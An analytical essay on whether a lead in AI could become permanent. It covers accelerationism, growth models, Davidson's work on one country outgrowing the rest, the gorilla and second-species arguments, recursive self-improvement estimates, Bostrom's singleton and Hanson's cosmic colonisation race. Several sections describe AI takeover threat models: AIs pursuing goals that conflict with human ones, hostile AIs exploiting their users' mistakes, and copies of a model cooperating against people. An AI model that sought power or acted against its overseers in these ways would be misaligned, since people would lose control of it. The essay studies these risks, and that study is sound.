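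Some people welcome the idea of AI systems succeeding humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, want technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, and that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it to grow. Many people who use the label just want faster economic growth and don't want AI to replace humans.

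Huxley's objection applies to the argument from physics. If physical laws favour whatever captures the most energy, that might help to predict what will spread, but it gives no reason to welcome the result. A program that felt nothing and filled the solar system with copies of itself would count as a success by the standard of energy capture.

Moravec and Sutton have a better argument, which doesn't depend on fitness. Parents accept that their children will replace them and will hold different values, and most people don't think this makes the future worse. If an AI system could think, feel and care about things, it might be prejudice to value its life less because it is made of silicon. This is a serious moral claim, but it supports only successors that have such lives, and winning a competition is no evidence that a system has one. The comparison with children also doesn't show that AI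 systems should displace humans, because children don't usually need to displace their parents to flourish.

Accelerationists can answer that natural selection also produced human values, so people have no neutral position from which to judge their successors. Huxley considered a similar argument and accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but he pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. The history of a value can explain why people hold it, but they need some other reason to decide whether to keep it.

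## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

Since early 2024, the best language model has typically held that position for about seven weeks. A lead could last much longer if it allowed its holder to stop everyone else from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chooses. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system.

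A permanent lead in AI would be dominance in the sense of control, and the argument for it doesn't use natural selection. It goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. If one project builds such a machine first, and each improvement helps it make the next, it may be far ahead before its rivals build their own. Bostrom thought a single winner likely if this process took days or weeks, and less likely if it took years, because several projects could then go through it at the same time. The argument depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how much power intelligence brings.

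### What a head start is worth

If two competitors grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Suppose their outputs are 1.2 and 1, and both grow by 10 per cent a year. After 50 years, their outputs are about 141 and 117, and the leader still produces 1.2 times as much as the other.

Now suppose that a competitor with twice the output also grows at twice the percentage rate. The simplest equation for this is

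d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*²,

and its solution is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *Y*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output. The same small lead then widens:

| Time *t* | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

This is growth with an exponent of 2, as with the self-copying molecules, but there is no fixed total to share, so the follower loses nothing. By *t* = 0.8 its output has grown fivefold and is small only compared with the leader's.

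In both cases, the follower stays a fixed time behind the leader. With 10 per cent growth, it reaches each level just under two years after the leader. Under the second equation, it reaches each level one sixth of a time unit after the leader, but the amount the leader gains during that delay changes.

The equation gives the leader infinite output at *t* = 0.833, so real growth would have to depart from it at some point. Suppose both competitors stop growing at a limit of 100. When the leader reaches 100, the follower has only 5.7, but it reaches 100 one sixth of a time unit later. If the follower's growth rate was 3 per cent a year at the start, that delay is about five and a half years. Even very strong feedback therefore gives only a temporary lead, unless the leader does something in that time that the follower can't undo.

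### One country against the rest

Tom Davidson applies this kind of growth to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He assumes that AI and robots will be able to do all the work that people do, a capability often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A country could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, so its growth would keep accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

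If each country had to grow by itself, the largest would eventually produce nearly everything, without attacking anyone. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries trade among themselves, together they are the larger competitor. If they start at 3 and the United States starts at 1, the equation gives 30 and 1.4 at *t* = 0.3, so the American share falls from 25 per cent to less than 5.

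Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold. But if the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be about 73 per cent, close to Davidson's figure of 70. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

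The leader would also have to limit trade with the others, which would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a country might accept the cost. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60 per cent of the total would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months.

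He takes the objection about copying more seriously. A leader has to discover each technology, while followers can imitate it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also help followers catch up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could make a lot of money by telling a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, and its companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

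Davidson therefore thinks that a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He considers the most likely case to be an American-led bloc extending its current restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try this.

A bloc that took the lead could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. A common ideology might hold them together, and a single country would face less risk because its government could stop a breakaway.

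A company would find this harder. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more machines and buildings than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. Davidson imagines a company that starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival catches up. It would have to double that every month to reach $512 trillion, but he estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI. He called it unlikely that a company would overtake the rest of the world this way, though he later added that it becomes more plausible if AI has improved itself well beyond AGI by then.

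### The gorilla problem

The other common argument for a decisive advantage is based on human history. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) observes that intelligence gives people power over other species. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than they are. Russell had called this the gorilla problem in a 2019 book. As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance, about ten million years ago, to the lineage that led to humans, whose larger brains then let them dominate the world. The gorillas' future now depends largely on what people decide.

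The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a similar argument the second species argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, divides it into four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will act by themselves in pursuit of large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
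4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo thinks there is a significant chance that all four claims are true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. If only the third claim is false, whoever the AIs obey may still gain a decisive advantage.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He doubts that intelligence best explains the control people have, which is limited anyway. One person without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and people have controlled most large animals for an even shorter time. They gained that control collectively, by accumulating knowledge over many generations. The standard view described in *Smart Enough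 to Go Extinct?* (2026) already includes such cultural learning in the general intelligence that lets humans adapt any environment to themselves.

This weakens the comparison between one clever machine and one clever ape, but the danger remains because AI systems could form a collective too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that an AI could cooperate with an unlimited number of others and far outdo any human organisation. Ngo also expects copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to matter during the transition from human-level to much greater intelligence. A copied program has everything the original learned, whereas a person needs years of schooling to learn what others know. AI systems also don't have to build a culture from nothing, because their training includes much of what people have written.

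But if collectives are what matter, a new AI system would have to compete with all of human civilisation, including the AI systems that work for people, whereas gorillas had no humans on their side. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that AIs would have no more reason to cooperate with people than people have to cooperate with gorillas. By the same reasoning, an AI with one goal has little reason to help an AI with a different goal, unless it gains something in return. Copies of one model might cooperate against people, but it is much less clear that rival companies' systems would.

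Even if AI systems displaced people, one system might not dominate the rest. Humans have great power over gorillas, but no person or nation has ever controlled all other humans. The gorilla problem is therefore a much stronger reason to fear that people will lose control than to expect that one AI will hold it permanently.

### How followers catch up

Copying has kept most leads in AI short. Davidson gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model built by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when given more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. And when a company sells access to its model, competitors can train their own models on its answers.

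People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were about four months behind the leaders in 2026, which shows how fast knowledge spreads at present. How much four months matters depends on how fast AI improves. A follower four months behind has about 79 per cent of the leader's ability if the ability of the best systems doubles every year, but about 6 per cent if it doubles every month. Developers could also stop publishing their models, which would lengthen the delay.

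A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks would mostly stop once AIs did the research, because no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the staff. The reader thought even a small nation with a head start of months or years could then outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This is a good objection to relying on staff movement and espionage to spread a leader's secrets. It applies less to copying from products, because a company can't sell a model's answers without showing them to its customers. A leader could keep its best model to itself, but it would then lose the income that pays for chips.

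Game theory gives another reason to expect a balance. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a plan that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan, and an extra move never hurts. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a similar idea about AI systems with goals that people don't share. He supposes that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains about as much. Under this assumption, if people with trustworthy AI systems control 90 per cent of resources and a hostile AI controls 10 per cent, each side should keep roughly its share.

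In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they can't understand. He added that an AI that respects its users' wishes may also respect their mistakes, which a hostile AI could exploit. He thought it unjustified to treat successful copying as the default. Christiano replied that he had meant successful copying as a premise for other arguments, and that he would like a better name for the research goal of making it true. He also worried that people might hand their resources to a hostile AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

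The strategy-stealing assumption is about groups of similar size. Where larger competitors grow faster, a small group can copy everything the leader does and still fall further behind, as the follower does under d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*². Strategy-stealing might therefore keep equal groups level, but it wouldn't close an existing gap.

Boudry's comparison with computer viruses and antivirus software has a similar limit, because those attackers and defenders have comparable tools and can study each other's methods. A defender with 6 per cent of the attacker's ability would be in a very different position.

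### How strong the feedback is now

These calculations matter only if AI progress begins to accelerate itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines what this would take. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems make AI progress faster and faster with no increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

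Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Economists measure each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by *e* per cent in total. If *e* is below 1, percentage growth slows down and the process fizzles out. If *e* equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates. (In the equation d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*², the elasticity is 2.)

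With some rearrangement, the condition for acceleration becomes a product of three numbers, which must be greater than 1:

- The return to research. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so this is roughly 1.
- The response of AI capability to better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement.
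- The increase in research effort from one more point on the index.

The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

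Even 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and their work is only one part of research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

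The evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is similarly mixed. As Cunningham and colleagues report, it found that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. But more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Anthropic still treats AI that can fully build its own successor as a future possibility.

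Such a system wouldn't necessarily make progress accelerate either, because other parts of research could hold it back. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million. If AI makes the first stage 100 times cheaper but can't improve the second, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Progress then almost stops until someone improves the second stage. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that help pick apples but mostly take the low-hanging ones, because so far the agents have mostly made the easier improvements.

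Some better algorithms are also useful only with more computing power. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. With 10 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If this model is roughly right, a laboratory that discovered a much better algorithm would still have to wait for more chips, which would give its rivals time to copy the algorithm.

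Revenue creates another feedback loop. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies. This loop could help a leader even if AI never speeds up research very much, although their estimate of 9 per cent against 15 does not include it. They warn that during a rapid acceleration, companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

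Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a note for METR (2026), they wrote that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They described their estimates as "very loose", so the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is too small to be very reassuring.

### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

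The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its scientists had built with help from spies. The United States hadn't used its lead to stop them. A large lead in AI could end in the same way if its holder didn't use it to stop rivals from catching up.

The leader could make its lead permanent by seizing something that followers could never obtain later. Davidson suggests the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose one country has 90 per cent of world output when it becomes possible to use the rest of that energy, and it takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. The other countries may eventually have equally good technology, but together they will still have only a ninth of the leader's resources. Davidson considers it plausible, but far from certain,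 that the first to arrive could take more than its share.

The leader could also use its advantage to stop anyone else from developing advanced AI, through sabotage, force or cutting off the supply of chips. This would be quicker than settling the solar system, but it would give other governments a strong reason to act first. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of the argument, so it shows at most what would happen if nobody tried to stop the leader.

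A permanent lead would require several things together. AI progress would have to speed up enough to turn a head start of months into a very large advantage. The leader would have to prevent copying during that time, then gain resources or control that its rivals couldn't take back even once they had the same technology. The rivals would have to fail to stop it while they still could. The leader would also have to stay united and keep control of its own AI systems, since otherwise the lead would pass to a faction or to the AI. A leader that did all this could become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority at the highest level, but the lead would be permanent only if the singleton lasted.

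## Whether competition has to continue in the long run

If nobody ever gains a permanent lead, states, companies and AI systems may go on competing indefinitely, and the traits that spread may be ones nobody wants. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that this could be a disaster and that only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

### Bostrom's two bad futures

Bostrom thinks the evolution of minds, language and science on Earth is weak evidence that evolution will keep producing better things, though people often trust that it will. Even if life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets, the only observers would be on the remaining one, looking back on a long history of progress.

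He describes two futures in which competition keeps producing complexity but eliminates what people value. Both could begin with uploads, which are human minds copied into software. In one future, uploads that hire specialised programs for arithmetic, language and decision-making outperform those that do everything themselves. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society of such programs in which nobody is conscious. In the other future, the workers are still conscious, but they no longer play, joke or make music, because those who do get less work done.

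Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep consciousness and such interests. They could lose the competition without dying out. If they kept all their property while more efficient competitors took everything else, their numbers might never fall, but their share would shrink towards zero. He counts this as a disaster too, because of what they could have done with the resources their competitors took.

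People have leisure today partly because they don't try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Children also take many years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads, however, could double their numbers in days. Resources can't grow that fast for long, because even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light must double the time it has been expanding to make its territory eight times larger. Income per upload would then fall until it barely covered the cost of running one.

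Something similar may have happened when farming replaced foraging. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than foragers, to judge by their skeletons. But farming fed many more people on the same land, and farmers took over most of the places where crops would grow.

Art and play might survive as a form of display, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom doubts this because software could prove its qualities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect it. Banks already prefer account statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth. He doesn't predict that either future will happen, but he argues that nobody has good grounds to be confident that they won't.

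### Why selection would stop at the top

People could try to prevent the more efficient competitors from arising. Bostrom thinks this alone would fail, because some people alive today would gladly upload their minds, copy themselves and give up leisure if that made them more numerous. He puts more hope in changing which traits selection favors.

A hypothetical country has two equally wealthy groups. Its efficient agents increase their wealth by 10 per cent a year and its eudaemonic agents by 5 per cent. If the government takes about 2.3 per cent of the efficient agents' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 7.5 per cent and neither displaces the other.

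But a neighbouring country with only efficient agents and no such tax still grows by 10 per cent. If the two countries start out equal, the neighbour is ten times as wealthy after a century. Bostrom concludes that a local power can't escape selection by protecting eudaemonic life, because selection then acts between countries instead of within them. A government that foresaw this might abandon the tax before it had fallen far behind. A singleton could keep the tax indefinitely because it would have no neighbours.

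Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a very capable AI, and it could leave its inhabitants free to pursue quite different goals.

Selection requires a population whose members differ. A singleton is a population of one, so the selection term of the Price equation is exactly zero. A singleton may have won a competition to reach its position, but it would keep that position by preventing competition, whether or not it was still the fittest. Its lasting dominance would therefore end "survival of the fittest" at the top level rather than result from it, which is the reverse of the popular argument that selection leads to a permanent winner. Selection could continue among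 the people, firms and programs below the singleton, under rules that it sets, which would be a breeder scenario for the whole world.

The loss of competition is also the main danger of a singleton. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people leave, and others see a better example abroad. None of this would help the inhabitants of a bad singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

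He nevertheless thought in 2005 that a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states and then to international organisations. That trend is less clear than it looks, since empires have also broken up, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

### Hanson's race for the stars

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects competition to last. In a 2009 essay he called the present a "dream time", a brief period when people are rich enough to keep beliefs and habits that don't help them reproduce.

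His best-known model of the far future is an earlier one, from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). In it, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it, because prior claims would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies differ in what they want and are free to act on it. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose ancestors did whatever it took to stay there.

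If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two reach new stars, its line doubles every generation. Suppose some of its descendants leave slightly earlier or fly slightly further, so that only one seed in 1,000 survives. They still maintain their numbers, and they pull ahead of the rest. Others can overtake them in the same way, until none can spread faster without shrinking in number. At a stable frontier, therefore, one seed from each colony survives on average, however many the colony launches.

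This process selects for the highest average speed that colonists can sustain, including the time they spend at each star. Colonists who use resources for anything else fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists would ignore anything that took too long to yield a benefit, such as collecting most of a star's light.

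He adds that slower waves of colonists with different preferences could later live on what the first wave left. Even this race might therefore have more than one kind of survivor. Similarly, one strain in Lenski's flasks lived on the acetate that faster growers left behind.

Hanson derives all this from assumptions that he says others might reasonably replace, and he lists property rights and coordination among colonies for further work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He notes that in biology, genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales.

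The model also needs many generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, which gives selection many chances to act. Long-range settlement would involve few generations and might lead to different strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses an extreme case from Armstrong and Sandberg, who argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. Under that plan, most of the settlement would be over before selection had much time to act.

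### What it costs to keep one's values

The number of generations matters because small losses compound. Suppose two civilisations start with equal resources, and one puts everything into growth and doubles repeatedly. If the other spends 1 per cent of its resources on its values at every doubling, it grows by a factor of 1.98 instead of 2, and after *n* doublings it has 0.99ⁿ times as much as its rival. If it waits until expansion is over and spends the 1 per cent once, it has 0.99 times as much, however many doublings there were.

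| Doublings | Its share if it pays at every doubling | Its share if it pays once, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 49.7% |
| 70 | 33% | 49.7% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 49.7% |

Seventy doublings would take a civilisation from one star to more than 10²¹, which is probably about as many as anyone could ever reach. A civilisation that was at a disadvantage in every doubling would still end up with a third of them. Its share would become negligible only if competition continued long after all the stars had owners.

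The researcher Carl Shulman argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that a civilisation can compete at almost no disadvantage if it waits until the end to act on its values. He imagines a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand just as ruthlessly and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Until then, their only disadvantage is that their probes must carry the instructions to do so. A probe needs an enormous amount of data anyway, so Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion, which would leave it a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

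A slower civilisation loses badly only if its rival has enough room to get ahead and surround it. If the two start ten light years apart and the handicap is one part in a trillion, the rival would have to travel about ten trillion light years to do this. The race would end long before that, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach. With a handicap of 1 per cent, the rival would need only about 1,000 light years, a small part of one galaxy. Shulman's conclusion therefore requires both a tiny handicap and a finite race.

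A commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of what remained unburned, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. He also expects digital error correction to make mutation far rarer than in living things. Another reader objected that the Eudaimonians would have to defend their stars afterwards, and that if defence takes a lot of resources, they may have none left for happy lives.

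Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, examines when the competitive disadvantage of having good values would matter. He distinguishes races that everyone would prefer to avoid from conflicts with a rival that wants the race for its own sake. Two civilisations that both want to use galaxies for something can agree not to waste them. Locusts, which want the race itself, have no reason to accept such an agreement. If burning a whole galaxy lets them reach the next one 1 per cent faster, they will burn it. Their rivals then have to either fall behind or burn galaxies too, which destroys what they wanted. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption fails here because rivals who copy the Locusts' strategy can't use it to achieve their own goals.

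Shulman's partial answer is that burning resources to expand faster brings less benefit as unclaimed space runs out, so those racing for territory have no reason to burn the last stars. Nobody knows the physics of space travel well enough to say how much would be left by then.

Good values could bring other handicaps. Carlsmith mentions refusing to lie or exploit others, having to protect fragile human bodies, and spending resources to keep one's values stable when a rival doesn't care what its descendants want. These handicaps could easily be larger than a trillionth.

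A reader of the talk put the chance that conflict in space favours the defender at about 80 per cent, because attackers have to cross enormous distances. If it does, whoever settles a star first could hold it with few resources. By this estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. But the reader also gave the counterargument that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, so the 80 per cent is little more than an informed guess.

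Carlsmith adds that a world of Locusts might not be worthless. They would need science and great intelligence to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He still thinks such a world could be very bad, and that the best futures would require limits on this kind of competitor. He is almost as worried about the limits, which could bring tyranny or an end to discovery.

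### Suppressing competition without a single ruler

Competitors have sometimes joined together without one dominating the rest. Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions, the subject of a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies.

In each case, something removed most of what members of the group could gain by competing with each other. An animal's body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells have nearly the same genes, and a cell that multiplies at the body's expense usually dies when the body does, as cancer cells do. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers eat most of them, so a worker passes on more genes by helping to raise the queen's offspring.

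These transitions moved competition up a level, where bodies still compete with bodies and colonies with colonies. That competition helps keep the groups together, because a colony full of selfish workers loses to one whose workers cooperate. A group that included everybody would have no such pressure to stay united.

Shulman applied similar reasoning to uploads in a 2010 paper. Many copies of one mind could share its aims so completely that each would accept deletion if that helped the others. He called such a group a superorganism and argued that competition would favour it over collections of independent minds, because it would waste little effort on internal disputes and could replace a disloyal copy with an earlier, loyal version. This might be bad for Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, if minds devoted to the group outcompete minds with lives of their own. But superorganisms might also make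 more reliable partners than governments, because the minds that made a promise would still be in charge centuries later.

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in 2025 whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, came from a similar merger. They descend from free-living bacteria but can now reproduce only inside a cell, so they would rarely benefit from harming it. Humans and AI are far from this position, because a company can copy an AI model without any of its users having children. Mitochondria have also lost nearly all their ancestors' genes, so such a merger would not necessarily preserve the weaker partner.

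Agreements can limit competition between parties that remain separate. In 1959 the countries with claims in Antarctica agreed to freeze them, and none has since fought over territory there. But Antarctica was worth little to them. An agreement about something more valuable needs a way to detect and punish cheating.

Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might solve this by letting others inspect their motives and by binding themselves permanently to an alliance. Agreement could also spread through a moral code whose followers favour each other. Once most potential partners follow the code, a newcomer does best to adopt it too. Bostrom would count a lasting agreement that governed everyone's behaviour as a singleton, even if nobody was in command. An agreement among only some competitors would create a larger competitor, as the transitions in biology did.

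### What could undo a singleton

Even without rivals, a singleton could change from within. Error-correcting codes can prevent random changes to stored values, but Bostrom points out that minds also change when they learn, gain new abilities or meet new ideas. A society that banned all such change would be safe from drift, but it would hardly be worth preserving. As a compromise, he suggests that an upload could copy itself before a modification and give the copy authority to reverse the modification if the results were bad.

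In a 2022 paper on AI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make values far more durable than any human institution has. An AI can keep an exact record of its founders' values, good or bad, compare many copies of itself, and restore any that have changed. They thought an institution built this way, if powerful enough to defend itself, could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

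Even a small risk of failure adds up over such periods. If a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in each century, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically none of lasting 100,000. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance that it ever collapses is below 2 per cent. A singleton could therefore be permanent only if its risk of collapse kept falling quickly enough.

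Distance would make this harder. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so rebels on the far side would have ruled for longer than recorded history before a central government could respond. An essay in Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising space could increase the chance of human extinction. Bostrom proposes giving every colonising probe the basic goal of obeying the singleton's laws and passing that goal on to its descendants, with stricter checks as technology improves. A singleton could also put off colonisation until it knew how to do this, though that would be a serious sacrifice if others were already expanding.

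By Bostrom's definition, a world government isn't a singleton if an alien civilisation is within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe only if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. When an audience member raised this problem, Carlsmith agreed that a civilisation that had restrained itself would probably lose to a fully grown, power-seeking one. He guessed that life is so rare that we will never meet another civilisation.

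*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) doubts that any singleton could prevent every threat to itself, since some threats may eventually destroy any agency, which could at most delay them. An obvious candidate is running out of usable energy. The last stars will burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, and no rival would then be left to take the singleton's place.
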